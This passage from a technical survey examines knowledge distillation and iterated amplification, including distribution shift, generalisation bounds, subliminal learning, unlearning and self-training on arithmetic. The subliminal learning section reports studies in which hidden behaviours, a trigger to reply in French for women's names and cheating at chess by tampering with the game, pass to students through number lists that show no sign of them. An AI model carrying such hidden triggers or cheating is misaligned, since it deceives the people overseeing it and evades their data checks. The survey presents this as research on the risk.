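On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed far below 99% even though the student was again identical to the teacher and could have matched it exactly. Adding artificial images raised agreement but lowered accuracy, because the student had been more accurate than its teacher and now copied more of the teacher's errors. When the teacher was a group of three networks, and therefore more accurate than the student, agreement and accuracy rose together. An amplified teacher should resemble the group of three, so an IDA developer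 has good reason to want high agreement.

Stanton and colleagues ruled out the student's size as the main cause of its mismatch with the teacher, and found similar problems with other networks, larger image sets and text. They concluded that training often fails to make the student closely match its teacher, even on the inputs used for distillation. This makes it risky to assume that the two will match on unfamiliar inputs.

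Later work gives fidelity a larger role. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong correlation between how closely a student matched a teacher of the same design and how much it gained from distillation, across several datasets and dataset sizes. As in the 2021 study, the match was never perfect and was measured on ordinary test data.

The teacher can also face unfamiliar inputs. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026) trained students on blends of two photographs, though the teacher had never seen such blends. For a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog, they compared the teacher's answer with the same mixture of its answers to the two original photographs. The difference showed that the teacher's signal mostly reflected confusion about the unfamiliar input and carried little information about how the classes relate. Yet the students became more accurate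 and much less overconfident, and they responded to the blends more smoothly than the teacher did. But the blends were made from labelled images, so the true labels could also guide the student. The copies in an IDA teacher may face unfamiliar subquestions that have no true labels.

### ShiftKD and two kinds of shift

Image researchers have tested standard distillation under distribution shift more broadly. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *ShiftKD*, compared more than 30 methods on five datasets. They distinguished between two kinds of shift, with p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution:

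- Diversity shift means that some features appear in only one of the distributions, as when a model trains on paintings and faces cartoons. Its size is ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|, summed over the features v found in only one distribution.
- Correlation shift means that a feature appears in both distributions but goes with different labels. Its size is ½ Σ √(p(v)q(v)) · Σ |p(y|v) − q(y|v)|, where the outer sum covers the features found in both and the inner sum covers the labels y.

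In an invented example, half the digits in both the training and test sets are red and half are green. In training, 90% of red digits and 10% of green ones are above 4, and in the test these percentages are swapped. Both colours appear in both sets, so the diversity shift is zero, but the correlation shift is 0.8. A model that learned to use colour would be wrong on 90% of the test digits. HANS is similar, because overlapping words are common in both training and test but no longer indicate the right answer in the test. If the training and test sets share no styles, the diversity shift is 1, its maximum.

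Zhang and colleagues found that few methods helped under every kind of shift, and that plain distillation was sometimes enough. Students benefited much less from the teacher's small probabilities on wrong classes, such as truck for a photograph of a BMW, once the distribution changed. This weakens one of the main arguments for learning from probabilities instead of labels when the goal is robustness.

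Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the inputs) also lost much of its value. Rewriting inputs may have produced large gains in Kannangara and Dutta's experiments because they designed their rewrites to break particular shortcuts, whereas the methods in ShiftKD include general-purpose ones, such as random image edits and blends. Augmentation probably helps most when a developer can anticipate the shift.

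### What a generalisation bound promises

*Two Mathematical Models* concerns the solution that training eventually reaches. Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, instead give a limit on how much worse a student may do on new examples than on its training data. For the teacher, the generalisation gap gen_T is the expected loss on new examples minus the loss on the training examples. The student's gap, gen_S, compares its loss against true labels on new examples with its training loss against the teacher's labels. The main result is:

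gen_S ≤ gen_T + σ√(2K)

σ reflects how much the teacher's gap varies from one training run to another. K is a KL divergence between two processes, one that produces the real dataset and the teacher, and one that produces the teacher-labelled dataset and the student. It grows when the teacher's labels differ from real ones, or when the student's training turns similar data into different models. With invented values of gen_T = 0.05, σ = 0.01 and K = 50, the student's gap is at most 0.05 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.15.

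If a student's training closely resembles its teacher's, the bound implies that the student's gap will not be much larger than the teacher's, provided that the teacher's gap varies as the theorem assumes. A second result limits how much smaller the student's gap can be, so if the teacher generalises badly, the student can do much better only by departing from the teacher's process, which makes K larger.

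Neither result guarantees accuracy, because a student that does equally badly on training data and new examples has a gap of zero. More data does not necessarily tighten the upper bound, because σ typically shrinks like 1/√n for n training examples while K can grow in proportion to n. K can be infinite, for example when the real dataset has single labels and the teacher supplies probabilities, since the original source could never have produced a dataset labelled with probabilities.

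The new examples come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Li and He call one part of K "dataset shift", but they mean the difference between real and teacher-generated labels on the same inputs.

A bound for out-of-distribution data would need another term. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1 and the correct answers stay the same, changing the input distribution can raise the expected loss by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. If a student is trained on sums of up to 20 digits and tested on 40-digit sums, the distance is 1, so the extended bound would hold even if every answer were wrong.

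### On-policy and off-policy distillation

The comparisons so far used fixed inputs. When a student writes long answers, a developer must also choose whether to train it on its own text (on-policy distillation) or the teacher's (off-policy distillation). *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) gives the usual view that on-policy distillation is faster and more effective.

On-policy training lets the student practise recovering from its own mistakes, which should help most on longer problems. However, the student still starts from the same training prompts, so there is less reason to expect an advantage on a new kind of task, where the prompt itself is unfamiliar.

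*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found in a controlled comparison that on-policy training can improve performance on harder tasks, but that the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence explained much more of the variation between students. The usual direction, KL(t ‖ s), penalises a student for assigning low probability to answers that are likely under the teacher. The reverse, KL(s ‖ t), penalises it for giving answers that are unlikely under the teacher. If a study changes both the direction and the source of the training text, an effect of the loss could easily be mistaken for an effect of on-policy training. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote no more than 2,000 tokens, so the result may not hold for longer reasoning.

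Reversing the KL divergence does not reliably improve performance under distribution shift. In Kannangara and Dutta's experiments, which used fixed inputs, it raised the Qwen student's score on Natural Questions from 40.9 to 43.7, but lowered the DeBERTa student's score from 47.8 to 43.7 on an out-of-distribution test of finding names in social-media posts.

Stronger support for on-policy distillation comes from rerankers, models that reorder search results. *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* (2026) describes students trained on about 89,000 examples and tested on a separate benchmark of 126 search tasks. On-policy students had a larger advantage on the new tasks than on the familiar ones. The proposed explanation is that the teacher judges rankings the student might produce, so its feedback covers more possibilities. However, the on-policy students learned mostly through reinforcement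 learning, with the teacher's judgements as rewards. The training objective, as well as the source of the rankings, may therefore have contributed to the advantage.

Well-tuned off-policy methods can also recover teachers' skills about as well as on-policy distillation, as *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found when one student learned from several specialist teachers. That comparison concerns the teachers' own specialities, so the result may not hold on OOD tasks. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) argues that a student trained on-policy can match its teacher almost perfectly in domain and still generalise incompletely outside it.

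Li and colleagues found that how well on-policy distillation generalises also depends on the teacher. When teacher and student shared an origin, the gains carried over to new languages, longer problems and other domains, while other pairs mostly improved on the trained distribution. The difficulty of the training problems made little difference, and problems the teacher never solved were still useful. An IDA teacher normally consists of copies of the student's predecessor, so it may have an advantage over a larger teacher from another source even before amplification makes it stronger.

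## What a student inherits on inputs it never trained on

How a student behaves outside its training inputs depends partly on the weights it starts from. If a new IDA student starts with its predecessor's weights, it already matches each of the teacher's copies on every input and only has to learn the effects of amplification. Christiano and colleagues did roughly this in their experiment by training a single student continuously.

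The clearest evidence that starting weights matter is subliminal learning, in which a student can pick up a trait of its teacher from training data unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025.

### A fondness for cats, learned from numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, ran the experiment as follows:

1. They gave a language model a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) telling it that it loved cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. This model was the teacher.
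2. They threw away every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
3. They trained a student on these answers. The student was the same model without the prompt about cats.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, chose cats in 3.1% of its answers before training and in 91.1% after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no such preference, chose cats 2.9% of the time.

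The student had copied its teacher's behaviour on questions about animals, which are very different from the number lists in its distillation data. But this did not work between every pair of models. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the experiments of Cloud and colleagues, a preference for owls passed between models built on the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

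A small image classifier shows the same dependence more cleanly. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits and has some spare outputs that its training ignores. The student trains only on images of random noise and only to match the spare outputs, so it never sees a digit or a label. When Li, Ying and colleagues started the student from the same random weights as the teacher, it classified 75% of real digits correctly. When they started it from different random weights, it scored 9.5%, about the same as guessing.

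### What one small step guarantees

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Let θ₀ be the starting weights that teacher and student share, and suppose that the teacher has taken one small gradient step, Δ, to reduce some loss of its own. J(x) is the derivative of the model's outputs on input x with respect to its weights, so it gives the change in output that a small change in weights would cause. To a first approximation, the teacher's output on x is therefore

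f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + J(x)Δ

The student, still at θ₀, differs from the teacher by J(x)Δ. If it trains to reduce half the squared difference, averaged over any set of inputs, its first gradient step with learning rate η is

step = η · E[JᵀJ] Δ

where E is the average over the training inputs. Multiplying by Δ shows whether the student moves in the teacher's direction:

Δ · step = η · E[‖JΔ‖²] ≥ 0

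A squared length is never negative, so the student never moves against Δ. Since Δ points down the slope of the teacher's loss, the student's step reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged, to first order. This holds even if the training inputs are unrelated to the teacher's task. It is not guaranteed for a student with different starting weights, because that student's outputs differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to Δ.

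The student can meet this guarantee without improving on every input in the teacher's task. In an invented example, a model has two weights and output f(x) = θ·x. Teacher and student start at (0, 0), and the teacher's task is to output 1 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1). One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 takes the teacher to (1, 1), so Δ = (1, 1). The student then trains to match the teacher on (1, 0) alone. This gives JᵀJΔ = (1, 0), whose product with Δ is 1, so the student's loss on the teacher's task falls, as guaranteed. But the student's second weight stays at 0, so its output on (0, 1) also stays at 0 however long it trains.

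All of the improvement comes from the input the student trained on. On some other inputs, the student's output moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's. For the input (1, −2), the teacher's step changed the output from 0 to −1, but the student outputs +1 after training.

Different training inputs or starting weights change the outcome completely:

| Student's starting weights | Training input | Weights after training | Output on (0, 1), where the teacher gives 1 |
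|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), as for the teacher | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0), as for the teacher | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 0 |

In the middle row, one well-chosen input is enough for the student to copy the teacher exactly. In the last row, the student matches the teacher perfectly on the same input, but its output on (0, 1) has changed from 1, the teacher's answer, to 0.

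This may be why the digit student learned more from random noise than from real images of digits. Li, Ying and colleagues argue that noise exercises more of the directions in which the weights can move, much as the input (1, 1) exercises both weights and (1, 0) only one. They found a similar pattern in Qwen, where the student chose cats in 90.8% of answers after training on the teacher's number lists, 63.1% after training on its responses to gibberish, and 34.3% after training on its answers to medical questions.

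Real training also takes many steps, and the theorem covers only the student's first. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that a teacher that has moved further from the shared weights gives a clearer signal, but that the student may recover a smaller fraction of the change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) also notes that the student's later steps might not move it towards the teacher. In the digit experiment, Li, Ying and colleagues found that the steps were noisy, but most of them moved the student towards the teacher's task, and this tendency lasted throughout training. It almost disappeared when the student and teacher started from different weights.

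### Why the theorem does not cover an amplified teacher

Amplification adds computation or context but does not update the weights, so the amplified teacher has the same weights as its copies. There is therefore no Δ, and the theorem does not apply directly.

Part of the derivation still holds. The student's first step is η · E[Jᵀδ], where δ(x) is the difference between the teacher's and the student's outputs on x. The guarantee holds again only if a single small change in the weights, Δ, would have produced all of these differences, so that δ(x) ≈ J(x)Δ for every training input.

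A system prompt may come close to this. The cat-loving teacher is a model altered only by context, yet its preference still reaches the student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains this by comparing the prompt to a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations whatever the input. Adding a constant to a layer is equivalent to changing its bias weights, so a student could learn the same shift through a small change in weights. In support of this, traits that the researchers could not induce with a steering vector did not transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, saw the same correlation in smaller models, but it disappeared once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference.

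Splitting a question into parts is less like adding a constant, because the correction an amplified teacher makes to a copy's answer to one 10-digit sum would be wrong for most other sums. A single change in weights might still produce all the right corrections if the student could already almost add long numbers, but nothing guarantees this. The theorem also guarantees progress only on a loss that the teacher itself has reduced by changing its weights, which an amplified teacher has not done. It therefore gives no reason to expect that a student trained on 20-digit sums will be right about 40-digit ones.

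### How much the models must share

Later experiments complicate the claim that teacher and student need the same starting weights. Tang and colleagues used families of small language models whose developers had varied the random starting weights and the order of the pretraining data separately. They trained thousands of students on number lists from teachers that preferred a particular animal, then counted how many students gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did.

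| Pythia models with 160 million parameters | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student are the same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer occurs even in the bottom row, so shared weights are not necessary for it, but they make a very large difference. "Same random weights" means that the two models had the same weights at the start of pretraining and diverged afterwards. An IDA student that starts from its predecessor's finished weights belongs in the top row.

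In a second family, OLMo, sharing the pretraining text mattered at least as much as sharing the random initial weights. This would fit the explanation in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that the two models need similar internal structures, and that they have to start out alike if training on similar data does not produce those structures.

The evidence that traits transfer between unrelated models is mixed. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two students trained on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher that loved cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. Ordinary prose seems to carry traits between models better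 than numbers do. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that such transfer is possible when the training questions cover many subjects.

The effect also depends on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, with a system prompt telling the student that it was ChatGPT. Under that prompt, 97.9% of the student's answers to questions about animals mentioned wolves. The figure was 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. The animal questions were new to the student in every case, but it showed the trait strongly only under the system prompt used in training.

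Nief and colleagues call the effect an artefact of LoRA, a training method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small add-on to them. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues disagree, because they produced the effect in a Pythia model while training all its weights. They also found that longer training could strengthen the preference but damaged the student's general language ability. The dispute matters for IDA because a developer may well train all the weights, and nobody has settled it for large models.

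Students can still pick up a teacher's preference through on-policy distillation. Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary web text while the teacher scored each token, and the students acquired the preference in fewer training steps than they did with number lists. A few hundred distinct texts, reused many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 texts.

### Skills and hidden rules

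A developer of IDA would care more about whether skills carry over than about a simple trait such as a favourite animal. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a skill that no model could have learned in pretraining. They generated a small random neural network and trained a Qwen teacher to predict its four outputs from its four inputs, which took 50,000 examples. The student started from the same base model and trained on the teacher's continuations of word lists and its answers to general instructions. The researchers had first removed all digits from this text, along with any words that appeared in the task's prompt.

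They scored predictions by R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions explain. The teacher reached 0.92, the student 0.38, and a simple linear formula 0.27. On out-of-distribution inputs the student's score dropped to 0.29. Some of the skill therefore passed to the student through unrelated text, but less than half of it, and the student beat the linear formula only modestly. The student had to learn from the teacher's probabilities to gain any of this skill. A student trained on the words alone learned to answer with four numbers but scored zero.

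Counting letters, which the base model could already do, though poorly, carried over better. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. When the correct count was higher than any in the teacher's training examples, the student was right only 11.1% of the time.

Harmful behaviour can also pass from teacher to student in this way. One teacher had learned to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on its number lists replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts and never to prompts with men's names. Another teacher was steered to cheat at chess by tampering with the game, and its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%. A developer who checked those number lists for French or cheating would find neither.

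In all these cases, the researchers had first given the teacher something the student lacked. In IDA, a student that continues from the same weights as the copies that make up its teacher already shares their hidden tendencies. The student doesn't need to learn these tendencies from the data, because it keeps them unless training happens to disturb them.

### Starting from fresh weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows what a student can keep in its weights but not display. Unlearning is further training meant to remove a capability, such as knowledge useful for building weapons, but it usually only suppresses the capability, and a little more training brings it back.

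Their first experiment used an idealised version. They trained one small model on English and Korean text, and a second, "clean" model on English only. They then trained two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights, to imitate the clean model in both languages. Both students came to match its outputs almost perfectly. When the researchers then trained the students and the clean model on Korean, the student that started as the bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the other was about as slow as the clean model.

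When the teacher was a model that had been through ordinary unlearning, a randomly initialised student likewise learned the abilities the teacher displayed, but mostly not the suppressed ones. This is evidence about which abilities further training can restore, not about how a student answers unfamiliar questions, and the students' distillation data included Korean. But every round of IDA is further training. If a student continues from its predecessor's weights, a capability that is present but not displayed after one round could return in the next.

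Fresh weights are expensive, because the student has to learn everything again. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore tried a compromise that damages the suppressed model before distillation repairs it:

new weights = (1 − α) · suppressed weights + αβ · random noise

With α = 0 the student keeps its old weights, and with α = β = 1 it starts from scratch. Damaging the weights more made the lost capability harder to relearn but required more training. For Korean, α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while for multiplication and division α had to be at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computation. It worked less well on a larger pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B, which scored about 5% lower on a test of general knowledge afterwards. The researchers suspect they distilled it on too little text.

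In IDA, a student that starts afresh avoids its predecessor's dormant faults but also loses any useful ability that the training questions never require.

### Teachers that fail on purpose

Imitating a teacher on one set of inputs can determine little about how the student behaves on another. This is clearest when the teacher behaves very differently on the two. In *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) used teachers whose owners had deliberately made them perform badly outside their intended domain, a technique meant to deter copying. One teacher classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection correctly, but its training had also rewarded it for treating photographs from a second collection, STL, as differently as possible. It put almost all of the STL photographs in one class and scored 10.4% on them, about the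 same as guessing.

The students had a different architecture, so they could not share the teacher's starting weights.

| System | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on STL |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.8% | 10.4% |
| Student distilled on CIFAR-10 only | 80.4% | 58.1% |
| Student distilled on both collections | 76.6% | 10.5% |

The student that never saw STL pictures during distillation did far better on them than its teacher. It had learned to recognise objects from the teacher's answers on CIFAR-10, which helped it on STL, and those answers showed little sign of the sabotage. When the distillation data included STL pictures, the student copied the sabotage almost perfectly.

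Here the student did better because it did not inherit its teacher's behaviour. The same failure is more likely to hurt an IDA student, because its amplified teacher should be better than the student on unfamiliar problems.

The choice of training inputs can also expose a fault that ordinary data would leave hidden. Hong and colleagues mainly studied developers who have no real images and use a second network to generate ones on which student and teacher disagree. When the teacher had been sabotaged, this search led towards images resembling those the teacher had learned to get wrong. In one test the student scored 48.7% on CIFAR-10 and 10.4% on STL, worse on both than the student trained on real CIFAR-10 images. An IDA developer who picked new training questions on which the student and its amplified teacher disagreed would find the questions where amplification helps most, but also those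 where the teacher is wrong.

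## Training on harder problems round by round

A developer can also choose new training questions by difficulty. The current model answers problems slightly harder than those it has trained on, learns from the answers, and moves on to harder ones. Some of the clearest evidence that this can work comes from an addition experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which a small model went from 16-digit sums to 100-digit ones. Some versions use an amplified teacher, while in others the model learns from its own unaided answers, which is called self-training.

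### The training loop

Lee and colleagues trained transformers with 14 million parameters from scratch, as follows:

1. Train the model on 2 to 5 million problems with correct answers, up to a fixed difficulty, such as sums of 1 to 10 digits.
2. Raise the difficulty by one step and have the model answer 50,000 new problems at that level.
3. On harder tasks, discard answers that look unreliable.
4. Continue training the same model on all the data so far. Half of the examples come from the newest set, and the rest come from the original labels and earlier rounds.
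5. Return to step 2.

An answer counts as correct only if every character is right.

| Task | Range with correct answers | Range after training on its own answers | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | 1 to 16 digits | 100 digits, almost perfect | None |
| Copying or reversing a string | 1 to 10 characters | Over 120 characters | None |
| Addition, ordinary order | 1 to 10 digits | 70 digits, over 98% | Length |
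| Multiplication | Up to 5 by 5 digits | 9 by 9 digits, almost perfect | Length and vote |
| Shortest path through a maze | 1 to 9 steps | 30 steps | Vote |

Writing the last digit first makes addition easier, because each digit of the answer depends only on two digits and a carry. In the usual order, the first digit of the answer may depend on a carry that starts at the far right.

The tasks without a filter involve no amplification, because the model trains on its own single answer to each problem. It cannot learn a better answer to a 17-digit sum from its own answer to that sum. But if most of its 17-digit answers are right, training on them makes it more reliable at 18 digits, and it can then produce the training answers for 18-digit sums.

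### How far each round reaches

Each round therefore requires the model to extrapolate, but only a little. Lee and colleagues measured how far by counting the lengths beyond the training data that the model still handled with over 99% accuracy. In copying and reverse addition, this number rose roughly linearly over successive rounds. When the string model reached 120 characters, it had trained on strings of up to about 110.

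This is evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation, but it does not show that training in rounds caused it. The training length also grew by one each round, so the margin may have grown only because the training data included longer problems. A model trained once on correct answers up to the same length might have extrapolated just as far.

A growing margin also lets the developer take bigger steps. If a model can always solve problems 10% longer than those it trained on, and each round covers the whole margin, the length goes from 100 to 110, 121 and then 133, doubling about every seven rounds. Lee and colleagues tried such a schedule and reached perfect 10-by-10-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. But they chose each step by checking the model against the true answers, which a developer without an answer key could not do.

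They also ran the addition task on two pretrained language models, Llama-1B and Llama-3B. The larger model extrapolated further, and both could take bigger steps between rounds than the 14-million-parameter model. However, the Llama models' pretraining data may have included long sums.

A sum can be unfamiliar in its carries as well as its length. A carry can pass along a whole row of digits, as in 99,999 + 1, but such long chains almost never occur in random sums. After ten rounds, with self-labelled sums of up to 19 digits, Lee and colleagues tested their models on 20-digit sums with chosen carry chains. The model that wrote the last digit first stayed almost perfect at every chain length, while the one that used the ordinary order fell to 80% accuracy when the carry ran through all 20 digits.

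### Filtering by length and by vote

Without filtering, accuracy on ordinary addition and the maze task collapsed after a few rounds. The model made little progress on multiplication. After seven rounds it got only 13.7% of 6-by-6-digit products right, even though it wrote out its partial products before giving the result and the problems grew by only one digit in one number at a time.

Many of the wrong answers were too short. In multiplication, the model often left out an intermediate step. The length filter discards any answer that is shorter than the longest one in its batch by more than two characters for addition or ten for multiplication. It can be used without the correct answers, but it relies on problems of the same size having answers of nearly the same length.

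The other filter is a vote. Lee and colleagues trained five multiplication models with different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. When the models had trained only on products of up to 5 by 5 digits, their average accuracy on 5-by-6-digit products was 31%, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right.

The second figure covers only the surviving answers, so it does not mean that the five models together could solve 93.3% of the problems. If each model were right 31% of the time, independently of the others, at least four would be right on only about 3.5% of problems. The other 6.7% of surviving answers were wrong. Models making unrelated mistakes would almost never agree on the same wrong product, so some of these mistakes must have been shared, and voting cannot remove shared mistakes.

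Both filters helped, but voting helped more than the length filter. With both, 6-by-6 multiplication was nearly perfect by round 7 and 9-by-9 by round 31. A single unfiltered model that labelled five times as many problems per round did worse than one that labelled the usual number, so the gain did not come from the extra data. Voting worked less well on unfamiliar lengths when all five models trained on one shared set of answers, probably because this made them more alike.

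Voting counts as amplification because the five models together are a more reliable teacher than any one of them. But Lee and colleagues used the vote only to select training data. Each model trained on those of its own answers that at least three others had confirmed, so it never received an answer it could not already give. The length filter also selects answers, but without using other models, so the addition run that used it is still self-training on cleaner data.

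A program can check a path through a maze without knowing the shortest one. Lee and colleagues compared a unanimous vote of three models with a program that checked whether each move was possible and whether the path ended at the goal. The vote worked about as well as the program. Checking the individual moves was much more useful than checking where the path ended.

### How many wrong labels the loop can absorb

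Lee and colleagues tested what causes a collapse by planting errors in the labels for reverse addition at round 5 or round 20, then continuing training for five more rounds. In some tests they replaced the answer with a random number of the same length. In others they imitated the model's own mistakes by changing some of the last three written digits by one, deleting up to three of them, or both.

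Accuracy held up until the errors passed a certain level, then fell sharply. The imitated mistakes reduced accuracy more than random numbers did, and the model tolerated more errors at round 20 than at round 5. In a separate test on 19-digit sums, accuracy held up even when 80% of the labels were random.

A model's own errors are not random, so this tolerance offers limited reassurance. When Lee and colleagues trained a model on its own 19-digit answers, it did worse than one trained on randomly damaged labels of similar accuracy. This is probably because a model can learn a systematic error, such as a tendency to drop a digit, alongside addition, while random errors contain no pattern to learn.

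The mistakes also tended to persist. The model's accuracy on 19-digit sums that it had labelled wrongly fell further in later rounds. It could still learn longer sums, apparently because it memorised the bad examples as exceptions.

Training on more self-labelled data can make a model worse. Lee and colleagues trained ten models on sums of up to 10 digits and had each label between 10,000 and a million 11-digit sums. Models that began below 98% accuracy on 11-digit sums got worse as the number of labels grew. Those that began above 98% showed no clear trend.

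### A teacher that works in steps

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, Zhang and Parkes (2023) used a teacher model that labelled sums by reasoning in steps, rather than only selecting training examples. The next version of the model learned to give the answers without the steps. They compare this to the way AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learns to predict the results of its own search.

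The researchers began with ByT5, a family of pretrained models that read text byte by byte, and taught the models two ways of adding. In fast addition, the model gives the whole answer immediately, while in slow addition it performs one step of the method children learn at school and leaves a shorter sum. For 4,827 + 3,516, the model's slow step is to add 7 and 6, write down 3 and carry 1, which leaves 482 + 351 + 1.

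Once the model had learned sums of up to N digits, it labelled sums of N + 1 digits like this:

1. Take one slow step, then answer the remaining sum fast. In the example, 482 + 351 + 1 gives 834, so the full answer is 8,343.
2. Go back and take two slow steps before answering fast, then three, and so on up to five.
3. Choose the answer that comes up most often among the five.
4. Do the same with the two numbers swapped, and discard the problem if the answers differ.
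5. Train the model to give the surviving answers fast.

An error in the fourth slow step doesn't affect the first three guesses, so the vote can often still produce the right answer, whereas in plain step-by-step work a single error makes the answer wrong.

The model also wrote its own new examples of the slow step, which had to pass a similar check with the numbers swapped, so this half of the scheme is filtered self-training. Only this half has to extrapolate, because the fast answers inside the teacher are for sums of N digits or fewer, which the model had already learned. After training on sums of up to 6 digits, the larger model performed the slow step almost perfectly at 7 digits, while its fast answers at that length were poor. The slow step always uses the last digits and shortens the sum by one digit, so it changes little when the sum is longer.

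The larger model (582 million parameters) was given correct answers for sums of up to 6 digits, then trained itself on sums of up to 28 digits before the process failed at 29. The smaller model (300 million parameters) was given correct answers for up to 8 digits and reached 24. Lee and colleagues summarise the work as going from 6 digits to 24, which combines the larger model's starting point with the smaller model's end point. A repeat with the larger model began self-training after 5 digits and reached 21, so the end point varies between runs.

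Zhang and Parkes also tested the finished students on longer sums, with fast addition only:

| Digits beyond the longest training sum | Larger model (trained to 28 digits) | Smaller model (trained to 24 digits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 98% | 91% |
| 2 | 88% | 33% |
| 3 | 79% | 0% |
| 4 | 52% | 0% |
| 5 | 26% | 0% |
| 6 | 2% | 0% |

Amplification extended the range of the larger model's training answers by 22 digits. The student remained useful for two or three digits beyond that range, then failed completely. Its accuracy at 30 digits hardly depended on how many carries a sum required, so it was not just solving the easy sums. But it had not learned a method of fast addition that works at any length.

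The step-by-step teacher needed checks on its answers. In earlier projects, models trained on their own output stopped improving within a few rounds, even in some projects that filtered the output. Zhang and Parkes blame "error avalanching", in which each version learns the previous one's mistakes and adds its own. In their tests, fast answers to longer sums were nearly useless as labels. Working step by step gave better labels, and the vote and the swap check reduced errors further. For the larger model, however, working step by step with only the swap check was about as good as the full procedure, so the vote may not have been essential.

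### Labels built from parts

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, tested whether an amplified teacher's answers make better training data than the model's own. Each pair of students started from the same model and trained on the same problems in the same order. One student learned from the model's direct answers to whole problems, and the other from labels that a program assembled from the model's answers to smaller parts, as in iterated amplification.

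For addition, the program joins two shorter sums side by side to make a longer one. From 27 + 31 = 58 and 46 + 12 = 58, it gets 2,746 + 3,112 = 5,858. This fails when the right-hand sum carries a digit into the left-hand one. From 27 + 31 = 58 and 86 + 32 = 118, it would get 58,118 for 2,786 + 3,132, but the right answer is 5,918. A filter can spot these cases because the right-hand sum has more digits than the numbers being added.

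The other tasks were finding a route through a chain of rooms and finding the longest run of one symbol in a string. The models were about the same size as Lee and colleagues' models. The figures below are averages over problems larger than those with correct labels.

| Task | Labels from direct answers | Labels from parts, unfiltered | Labels from parts, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 8 to 23 digits | 0% | 33.5% | 93.7% |
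| Routes, 2 to 13 rooms | 0% | 80.9% | Not needed |
| Longest run, 11 to 83 symbols | 75.9% | 97.0% | 97.6% |

Direct answers helped only in the longest-run task, where the starting model already scored 59.8% on the longer strings. Self-training can improve extrapolation only if the model can already extrapolate to some extent.

The result of zero for addition seems to contradict the results of Lee and colleagues, so Shin and colleagues repeated the test with the length filter and a schedule of one extra digit per round. Starting from correct sums of 3 to 7 digits, the model learned to add 9-digit numbers in the first round and got no further in the next 15. Its labels for numbers of 10 or more digits were mostly wrong but had the right length, so they passed the filter. With labels built from parts, the same starting models reached 23 digits in eight rounds, with at least 97% accuracy at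 every length and about half the computing time.

This was only an approximate repeat of the experiment by Lee and colleagues, who started from correct sums of up to 10 digits and used larger training batches. Either difference could have given their starting model a wider margin. Even so, self-training depends on a margin that is hard to know in advance. Labels built from parts avoid this problem because the model answers only parts of a size it can already handle, and the program does the rest.

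The accuracy of the parts made a large difference in the route task. A starting model that solved 99.4% of single rooms led to the 80.9% in the table, while one that solved 79.9% led to only 19.4%. Labels built from parts can also miss patterns that cross the join between them. In the longest-run task, a label can never contain a run longer than the longest one within either part. The student's accuracy was close to zero on test strings where a run across the join was three symbols longer than that.

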